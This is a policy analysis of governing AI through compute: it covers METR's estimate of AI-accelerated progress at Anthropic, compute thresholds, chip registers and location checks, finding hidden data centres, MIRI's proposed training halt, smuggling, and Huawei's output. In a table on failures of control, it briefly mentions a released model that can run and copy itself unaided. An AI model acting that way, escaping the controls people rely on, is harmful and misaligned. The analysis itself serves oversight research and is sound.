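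The calculation depends on METR's estimate of 1.9, which is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models. METR says the lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores implied, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. It also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

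The method for detecting a speed-up also has limits. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which describes how to combine many benchmarks into one scale, looks for a single date on which progress changed pace, but real accelerations might be gradual. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, which beat the previous record by five points and was above the trend for reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call this result "just one data point" on whether AI is speeding up research.

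Other internal measures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has been doubling roughly every month. Their use could double without the research going any faster.

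Companies also decide which numbers the public sees. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version gave a central estimate only slightly below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, later agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say by how much.

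AI systems still mostly assist Anthropic's researchers instead of replacing them. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Even so, the speed-up should have surprised some forecasters. As Zvi points out, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year.

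Nobody has yet observed how fast automated research goes without new chips. Anthropic's compute spending was still growing about fourfold a year, according to an estimate in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. A company that expects its compute to keep growing also would not have met the obstacle that sceptics describe.

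### How much weight to give news about chips

Suppose growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, growth in effective compute slows by 26%. If efficiency at the frontier rises tenfold a year, it slows by only 18%. If efficiency gains depend on experimental compute and slow in proportion, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, it slows by 43%. Whether better methods depend on chips therefore matters more to the forecast than whether efficiency triples or rises tenfold.

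A delay to a record-size training cluster should change a forecast less if the developer can get better results by letting its models reason for longer during inference on the chips it already has. A shortage that affects all chips should change the forecast more than such a delay, because agents, experiments and training runs all use the same supply.

For automated research, Davidson's formula gives the effect of doubling a laboratory's chips before and after AI multiplies its research labour by 100.

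| Elasticity | Gain in pace from doubling chips, today's labour | Same, with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 38% | 80% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 46% | 8% |

If sceptics are right and the elasticity is well below one, news about chips becomes more important as AI takes over research, because the researchers will be short of compute. At an elasticity of two, it would hardly matter. These figures assume a fixed amount of labour, but a laboratory could also use the extra chips to run more AI researchers, which would raise the gain in every case.

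Until someone measures the elasticity, forecasters have no good reason to stop paying attention to chips once AI does most of the research. The memory shortage may provide a test. If a leading laboratory received few new chips for a year and its models kept improving at the same pace, that would be much better evidence for a high elasticity than any estimate from manufacturing. If its progress stalled while its AI researchers kept getting better, the sceptics would have the stronger case.

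## Why chips and data centres give governments something to regulate

A government that wants to influence AI development could try to control data, algorithms, researchers or computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is the easiest of these to govern. Officials can detect it, withhold it and count it, and a few companies control the key steps in making it. Their argument doesn't establish that governments are willing to regulate it.

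### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues rated each input to AI, and the finished model, on the four properties.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
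| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Data and algorithms are hard to regulate because people can copy them almost for free, and no official can recall the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Researchers' skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can control where they work. A chip, by contrast, has a fixed computing capacity that only one user can use at a time, and whoever holds the chip can shut out everyone else by unplugging it.

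These ratings are judgements from 2024, but more recent facts mostly support the ratings for computing power. Outsiders can detect large sites and estimate their size. For example, in September 2026 Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated that the data centre had the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips and 237 megawatts of IT power.

Governments can also withhold chips, at least partly. After three years of American export controls, Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, according to figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). These are probably H100-equivalents, since the total matches Epoch AI's count in that unit. China's share of under 6% is very low for the world's second-largest economy, though it may leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or buy secretly.

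Chips are easier to count than the computation they perform. Using only public information, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to named companies. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent way to check them.

The chip supply chain is still as concentrated as it was in 2024. But its key companies are spread across the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so even the US government needs other governments' help to control the whole chain.

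### The comparison with fissile material

Many proposals for regulating chips borrow from the control of uranium and plutonium. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor national rules on AI, and an agreement under which only countries that comply could import the most advanced chips.

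Chips are harder to control than fissile material in several ways. The amount of fissile material a bomb needs is fixed by physics, whereas better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability. Each new bomb needs more material, but a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes, and a thief needs only a few chips to run a stolen copy. Fissile material is radioactive, while a switched-off chip in a warehouse emits nothing an inspector could detect from outside. Companies also bought millions of AI chips before any international register existed.

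Highly enriched uranium remains usable for centuries, but AI chips become outdated within a few years. This helps regulators, because a country cut off from new chips steadily falls behind.

### Three uses of control over chips

Governments can use this control to learn who is able to train large models. An official can estimate how many chips a site has and calculate how long they would take to complete a training run of a given size. At 35% utilisation, the Omaha site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days. The estimate shows only that the site could have trained such a model, so the official can then ask the operator what the site did in that time, require cloud companies to report large customers, and compare the answers with a register of chip sales.

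Governments can also influence who gets chips. A government can help universities by buying chips and giving researchers time on them. It can deny chips to a rival by setting controls based on chips' rated performance, requiring a licence for each export, and refusing licences for sales to certain buyers. Ansari notes that these controls depend on officials being able to find out where a chip goes after the sale and who rents time on it, which the controls do not ensure. Belfield would also use access to chips as a reward, allowing a company to assemble a large cluster only if it accepted oversight of its training runs.

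The third use is to enforce rules. A regulator can order a cloud company to stop serving a developer, or a data centre operator to cut the power. Designers have also proposed chips that enforce limits themselves. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each with a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised calculation. When the allowance ran out, the circuit would need a new licence. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that could start a risky training run only if several parties agreed.

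### How a compute threshold works

A rule on AI development has to specify which models it covers, usually with a compute threshold. Before training, the developer estimates the total FLOP of the planned run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has to notify the regulator, assess the risks or submit the model for testing, depending on the law.

Belfield explains that regulators would prefer to act on a model's abilities, but often nobody knows these until after training, when someone could already have stolen or misused the model. Regulators can act earlier on compute because it is known in advance. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons not to rely only on rules about how people use finished models. One copy can run on so few chips that officials will never find every copy, and a model used in a seemingly minor setting can still cause great harm, for instance by helping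 someone design a pathogen.

Compute is nevertheless a poor measure of danger. Grok 4 used more compute than any other known model but was not clearly the most capable, and a small model that specialises in biology might be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. A compute threshold works best as a first filter to select a few models for capability tests.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As companies use more compute for training, it covers more models every year, including many that are well behind the leaders. For this reason one group of researchers, cited by Ansari, has recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because if efficiency triples each year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 in about two years. The threshold should therefore rise with the largest training runs if the rule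 is aimed at the leading companies, but fall as algorithms improve if the rule is meant to prevent a particular capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a new model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute.

### Checking that a rule is kept

Verification means checking that a company or state follows such a rule. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: making sure that chips in monitored sites are not used for anything forbidden, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding any chips kept elsewhere.

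A chip register helps mainly with new chips. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number, owners report every transfer, and inspectors check whether a random sample of chips are at their recorded addresses. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider tracking chips from the factory more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

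A chip could also prove roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, and using several servers can narrow down the area. Scher and Thiergart warn that the key must stay inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

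Inspectors can check declared sites with existing technology, by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. It is much harder to establish what the chips are calculating, and inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs have to tell training from inference.

Governments could restrict the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder training across those groups while still letting people use finished models. Users of a finished model exchange text, which takes up very little data, while training across several groups of chips means exchanging corrections to the whole model. A link of one gigabit a second can carry tens of millions of tokens every second, but would need more than four hours to send one full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters. Scher and Thiergart think such limits would require only small changes to existing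 equipment, along with physical access to the site.

Inspectors can also check how the chips' time was used. The operator lists every job, inspectors rerun a sample to confirm the list, and the operator then has to show that too few hours are left over for a forbidden run. A hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. At 35% utilisation, training a model with 10^24 FLOP takes about 790,000 chip-hours, or 11% of that total. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for at least 89% of the site's time, and more if the run could be spread over several months. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the whole site would take about nine years to reach it, so a rough check would be enough. Low limits are therefore much harder to verify than high ones, at known sites as well as hidden ones.

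### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each could reveal a violation that the others missed. The table combines its assessment with those of Ansari and of Scher and Thiergart.

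| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Usable now | Needs physical access to the site |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Depends on the loyalty of those involved |
| Cloud companies' billing records | In use for other purposes | Misses chips that companies run themselves |
| Power monitoring | Usable for rough detection | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
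| Classifying jobs by power and network use | Works if the operator cooperates | No systematic test against deliberate disguise |
| Location checks by signal delay | Needs more secure chips | Fails if someone extracts the key |
| Network taps and sensors | Needs research | Unsolved technical problems |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research, no working prototype | Owner may tamper with the chip |

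The existing methods are good enough for domestic regulation of companies that mostly cooperate. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The least developed methods are those that would matter most between rival states, which might use their intelligence services to cheat.

Estimates of how soon the hardware could be ready differ. Ansari cites 18 months to four years to develop secure features inside chips, and another four years for them to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a secure processor mounted beside the chip in under two years, then add it to existing hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives one to two years for the equipment in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree to audit each other's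 data centres. Rodriguez and Cox report that this equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Much of the difference depends on whether engineers can retrofit old chips, though fast growth would also help. If every new chip had a meter and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, metered chips would provide 62% of computing power after one year and 85% after two. But the older chips would still work, and a government planning to cheat would hide those.

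### Finding an undeclared data centre

How easily outsiders can find an undeclared site depends mostly on its size. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions, with training times calculated at 35% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 8 hours | 33 days |
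| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual cooling plant for its size | 3 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 33 days | 9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 11 months | 90 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with this equipment stands out. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Four sites are a small sample, but the difference in cooling equipment between larger and smaller sites explains the result.

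Electricity records are less useful for identifying smaller data centres. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide. An owner could disguise a building or obscure who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could then escape notice, though hiding it would be difficult, and they give no probability. They estimate from sales figures that roughly a million chips have no traceable owner, which sets an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

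The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments in Plan A could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. A more specific estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With a world stock of about 52 million H100-equivalents, that is 52,000 to 730,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% to 49% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

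The project expects a hidden effort of that size to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But this depends on how much progress is possible without more chips, and the estimates of diversion rely on judgements that the project's researchers disagreed about. A rival probably could not secretly match the largest known sites, but it is much less certain that a rival could not secretly train one large model.

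### MIRI's proposed agreement

The most demanding design comes from the AI safety group MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more dangerous AI while letting people use current applications.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4 and a five-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Monitoring would start at 10^22 FLOP for training and at the equivalent of 16 H100s for clusters. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start their bans at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

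The agreement would require owners to move their chips into monitored facilities. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine, and chip factories that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. The agreement would also restrict dangerous AI research, which makes it more intrusive than a rule about hardware alone.

A cluster of 16 H100s would need almost six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster limit must be meant mainly to stop someone from combining many small clusters. Hidden capacity is the weak point, because a thousand H100s could break the training limit in about a month, in a building that no one could identify from satellite images. MIRI's limits would therefore depend much more on sales records, informants and control of new chips than on satellite images. A higher limit would be easier to verify, but it would make it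 easier for developers with better methods to train a dangerous model legally.

### Objections and replies

Monitoring can expose private data and trade secrets. For domestic rules, a cloud company can count a customer's chip-hours and alert the regulator when the total nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This works well for ordinary reporting but less well for a treaty, because checking what a rival's chips computed means rerunning some of its work. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning it on small clusters that both sides trust, but nobody has built one for the purpose.

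A government that can switch off other people's chips might use that power against political opponents or commercial rivals. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action and would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for months. In Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did so, so there would be no single world regulator. These safeguards depend on the institutions that maintain them, and a remote off switch would still be in the chips if a later government abolished the safeguards. That is a reason to prefer inspection and reporting wherever they are enough.

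Ordinary users should barely notice a rule with a high threshold. Belfield expects such rules to affect five to ten companies, each of which trains a frontier model only once or twice a year. MIRI's limits are much lower. According to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, MIRI chose a limit of 25 gigabits a second for connections between chips, faster than almost any home internet connection, so that individuals would not break the rules by accident. The limits would still affect universities. The sample for the image classifier included a small university cluster that used about half a megawatt, enough for several hundred H100s.

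It may also be too early for strict rules, since nobody can yet say how much compute makes a model dangerous. Baker and colleagues accept that even perfect verification of a badly chosen rule would achieve little. Sastry and colleagues would restrict compute only where the possible harm is too serious to deal with afterwards, and would review the controls regularly. But this objection applies much less to developing ways to verify compliance. Secure chips and trusted clusters take years to build, so a government that waits until it is sure it needs a rule may have no way to check compliance.

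## What weakens control through chips

Control through chips works only while dangerous models need a lot of compute and governments know where that compute is. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the fullest account of how both conditions could fail. Barnett works at MIRI and starts from its proposed agreement to halt the development of more dangerous AI. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to enforce such a halt, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

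| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | – |
| Training thresholds | – | Training spreads over small clusters; limits on research fail | Algorithms improve; new methods or longer reasoning replace large training runs |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run and copy itself unaided |
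| Politics | Companies lobby against limits; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries | – |

A government can reverse its decision to refuse inspectors, but nobody can withdraw a better algorithm once researchers know it. The problems also make each other worse. For example, better algorithms let a thousand hidden chips train a more capable model.

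An institute that wants a halt has a reason to stress that time is short, so Barnett's claims need checking against other evidence. Ansari, who approaches the question as a computer engineer, also thinks the opportunity is shrinking, and expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough for built-in meters only for about as long as the meters would take to develop and spread.

Part of Barnett's argument assumes that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous, which he defines as able to cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to develop another model that could. But METR estimated in October 2026 that AI accounted for most of a near doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. If that counts as substantial help, part of the window for control through chips has already closed.

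### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

A compute threshold guards against a capability only while that capability takes more compute than the threshold allows. If it takes R FLOP with today's methods, the threshold is T, and efficiency improves g-fold a year, the protection lasts

years = log(R ÷ T) ÷ log(g)

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP because it believes a dangerous model would take 10^27. This tenfold margin disappears in 2.1 years if training efficiency improves threefold a year, and in one year if it improves tenfold. After two years, keeping the margin would require a limit of about 10^25 FLOP in the slower case and 10^24 in the faster one.

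Over time, smaller clusters also become enough to train the same capability. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the table shows how long it would be until someone could train it in a year on a given number of H100s at 35% utilisation.

| Chips | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Efficiency improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 H100s | 4.1 years | 2.0 years |
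| 16 H100s | 5.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 H100 | 8.3 years | 4.0 years |

Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that point is more than eight years away for this capability, and further away for one that needs more compute today. Faster chips would bring the date forward somewhat.

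He cites estimates that research cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and says that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well as on chips. Such a short limit fits only the top of his range. In six months, a 60-fold yearly gain cuts the compute needed by a factor of nearly eight, but a threefold gain cuts it by a factor of only 1.7. The highest estimates are for catching up with existing models. If a ban came before anyone had trained a dangerous model, there would be none to catch up with, so threefold is the better guess.

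The ban might slow the gains from better methods. If those methods come mostly from experiments on large numbers of chips, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a rule that stopped the experiments would keep its threshold effective for longer. It would not have this effect if a few clever people with small clusters could find the same methods. Nobody has tested this under a real ban.

### More models above the threshold

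The growing number of large models is a separate problem for rules that permit large training runs but attach duties to them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 10 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. A model is notable if, for example, it sets a record, attracts many citations or has many users.

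The projection starts with the largest training run of each year, which Epoch AI calculates from investment, hardware prices and the length of runs. It assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest much as they were between 2010 and 2024, adjusted for how many developers stay close to the leader. The total number of notable models grows 18% a year. A computer draws that many models from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

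In the central case, the largest cluster of 2030 costs $200 billion. Epoch AI first assumed about $300 billion but lowered the figure because all the runs together would have needed too much electricity. A conservative scenario, in which investment stops at $30 billion per cluster and only one or two developers keep up, gives 61 models by 2030, while an aggressive scenario gives 528.

The count so far is much lower, but it does little to test the projection because the estimates stop in mid-2025, and the true number could easily have reached 10 by the start of 2026. Among 33 models that Epoch AI identified as having used at least 10^25 FLOP, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and Grok 4 brings the total to three. Claude Opus 4 may be below 10^26, since its likely range is 5×10^25 to 2×10^26.

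Outsiders' estimates of training compute are too rough to decide which models a law covers. When Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores for models whose real figure it knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also found 22 models that might have passed 10^25 FLOP but could not tell whether they had. A regulator therefore needs the developers' own records.

From 2028 to 2030, the central projection adds about 78 models a year, or three every two weeks. An agency with enough staff could probably handle that, but not one set up to watch the five to ten companies Belfield had in mind. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would help only temporarily, since Epoch AI expects more than 100 models above that level by 2030. These figures count a model and its later variants as one, so a law that treated every substantially retrained version as a new model would cover more.

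### Training over many small clusters

A developer who could train one model across many small clusters would not need a site large enough for satellites to find. Researchers are developing training methods that need much less communication between chips than usual, and Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing them.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest multi-site run reported so far, for GPT-4.5, used about 6.4×10^25 FLOP. Google trained Gemini 1.0 in a similar way, but both it and OpenAI use very large data centres and can afford fast private links between them. Their runs therefore provide little evidence about training over hundreds of small clusters with ordinary connections. Barnett gives no example of a frontier-sized run done that way, and is concerned instead about where the research is heading.

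Spreading a run across more sites makes them harder to find, but it does not reduce the number of chips the run needs. Completing 10^26 FLOP in a year takes about 9,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, and more if slow connections between sites leave chips idle. Someone has to buy or rent these chips, which leaves records unless they come from a black market. Ansari points out that customers can also divide their work among several cloud companies, each of which sees only a part. The companies would have to share their records to notice the total.

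Barnett considers several responses, including limiting the memory in an unmonitored cluster, lowering the limit on cluster size, and having internet providers or intelligence agencies search for the pattern of data that such training would produce. Each would affect more ordinary computing than the rule it replaces, and a competent state might still evade the searches.

### When the model already exists

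A training threshold does not count the computing power a model uses after training, so a developer can keep the training run below the threshold and then let the finished model reason for longer or make many attempts at each problem. But if a model is dangerous only when it reasons for very long, running it that way may take so many chips that it is practical only in large data centres, which governments would already be monitoring.

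Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips and running it takes a few. The best downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which just fits in the memory of four Nvidia B300 chips or 13 H100s. MIRI's agreement would start monitoring at 16 H100s, so Barnett is probably right that a dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

For this reason he would rather stop the training of such a model than try to contain it afterwards. Developers keep many copies during training, on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Publishing the model would make it even harder to contain. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap also holds for more dangerous skills, a government that waits for a closed model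 to show one may have only about half a year before anyone can download a similar model.

However, a few chips can run only a few copies. Epoch AI's figures imply that each of Nvidia's recent chips can produce about 150 tokens a second when running the open model Kimi K2.6 on long inputs. If an agent writes 50 tokens a second, eight chips could run about two dozen agents, which may be enough for a serious cyberattack. A million agents would need about 340,000 chips. That is nearly a quarter of the number of H100-equivalents in Colossus 2, and each of these chips is faster than an H100, so the agents would need an even larger share of Colossus 2's computing power.

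Once a dangerous model exists, control over chips could therefore still limit how many AI researchers or workers a company or state can run, but it could not prevent harm that takes only a handful of copies of the model.

### Smuggled and widely sold chips

Smugglers have sent large numbers of AI chips to China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

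Epoch AI combined two estimates of chips diverted to China. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which describe about 280,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI reduced that total because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of such trade, and got a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the volume each one handles, and came to about 700,000.

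The first estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate, which is based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where about 25% and 33% of cases are detected. The rate for chip smuggling could be quite different. But the second method does not use that rate, so the rough agreement between the two estimates is more convincing.

Other evidence suggests a similar scale. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces and inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole difference was AI servers, sold at the price in the largest American indictment, about 180,000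 H100-equivalents reached China through Malaysia alone. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, studied six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

The usefulness of the smuggled chips for large training runs depends on how many each buyer has. Together, 660,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five days. But one seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s would take 30 years. Some buyers got far more. In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted, though it is unclear how many buyers shared them.

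Smuggling is only part of the wider spread that worries Barnett. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% elsewhere. Most of the computing power in that last group is legal, and much of it is probably in large data centres that are easy to find. But if the 18% share holds, these other countries will have about nine million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, a thousand times as many as a one-year run of 10^26 FLOP requires. Even a very small untracked fraction could break a low limit.

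### China's own chips

If China could make plenty of AI chips, other countries could no longer limit its computing power by refusing to sell it chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has already overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. This was partly because Nvidia's official sales to China had paused.

Huawei is still far from replacing the chips China cannot buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% using the high estimate for Huawei and the low one for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100.

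Memory is the main obstacle to Huawei's production of AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to have enough capacity to make the logic dies by the end of 2025. But Huawei has depended on foreign high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

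The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, saying that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, on which a hundredfold increase from 2026 would take Huawei past Nvidia even if Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold. The Council's comparison with legal exports is more useful. Three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would be over three times Huawei's output that year, and more than four times the central estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. A change in American policy could therefore weaken the controls more than smuggling has.

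Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives a physical check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put this at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Later that month, a new estimate of 1.475 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 lowered the share to about 5.5%. For the same computing speed, Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 and costs about 2.5 times as much to build.

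Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building opened 20 months later. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when the largest American sites should have over 3.5 million. Horinger may not be China's largest site, and Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rented foreign ones. Two analysts at ChinaTalk put China's total at 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, one by counting chips and cloud access, the other by estimating what Chinese AI workloads need.

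Horinger has only a small fraction of Colossus 2's computing power, which shows that controls can hold a rival well behind the leader. That gap is much less reassuring for anyone who wants to enforce a fixed limit on training, because Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks at 35% utilisation, or somewhat longer if Huawei's less mature software left the chips idle. Chinese developers are already trying such hardware for training. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others.

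China's chip factories would be less of a problem for an agreement that included China, because inspectors could count their output as they would TSMC's. Barnett thinks tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold, and Huawei's dependence on few suppliers supports his view.

### What still needs large sites

The evidence does not suggest that developers can reach the frontier without very large sites. The leaders also use better algorithms, and they have far more chips. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute and no new chips would take about four years to match the leader's current model if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or two years if it grew tenfold each year. By then, a leader free to continue would be well ahead. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead for some time, but a lead of a few years does not protect against a capability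 that is dangerous no matter who has it.

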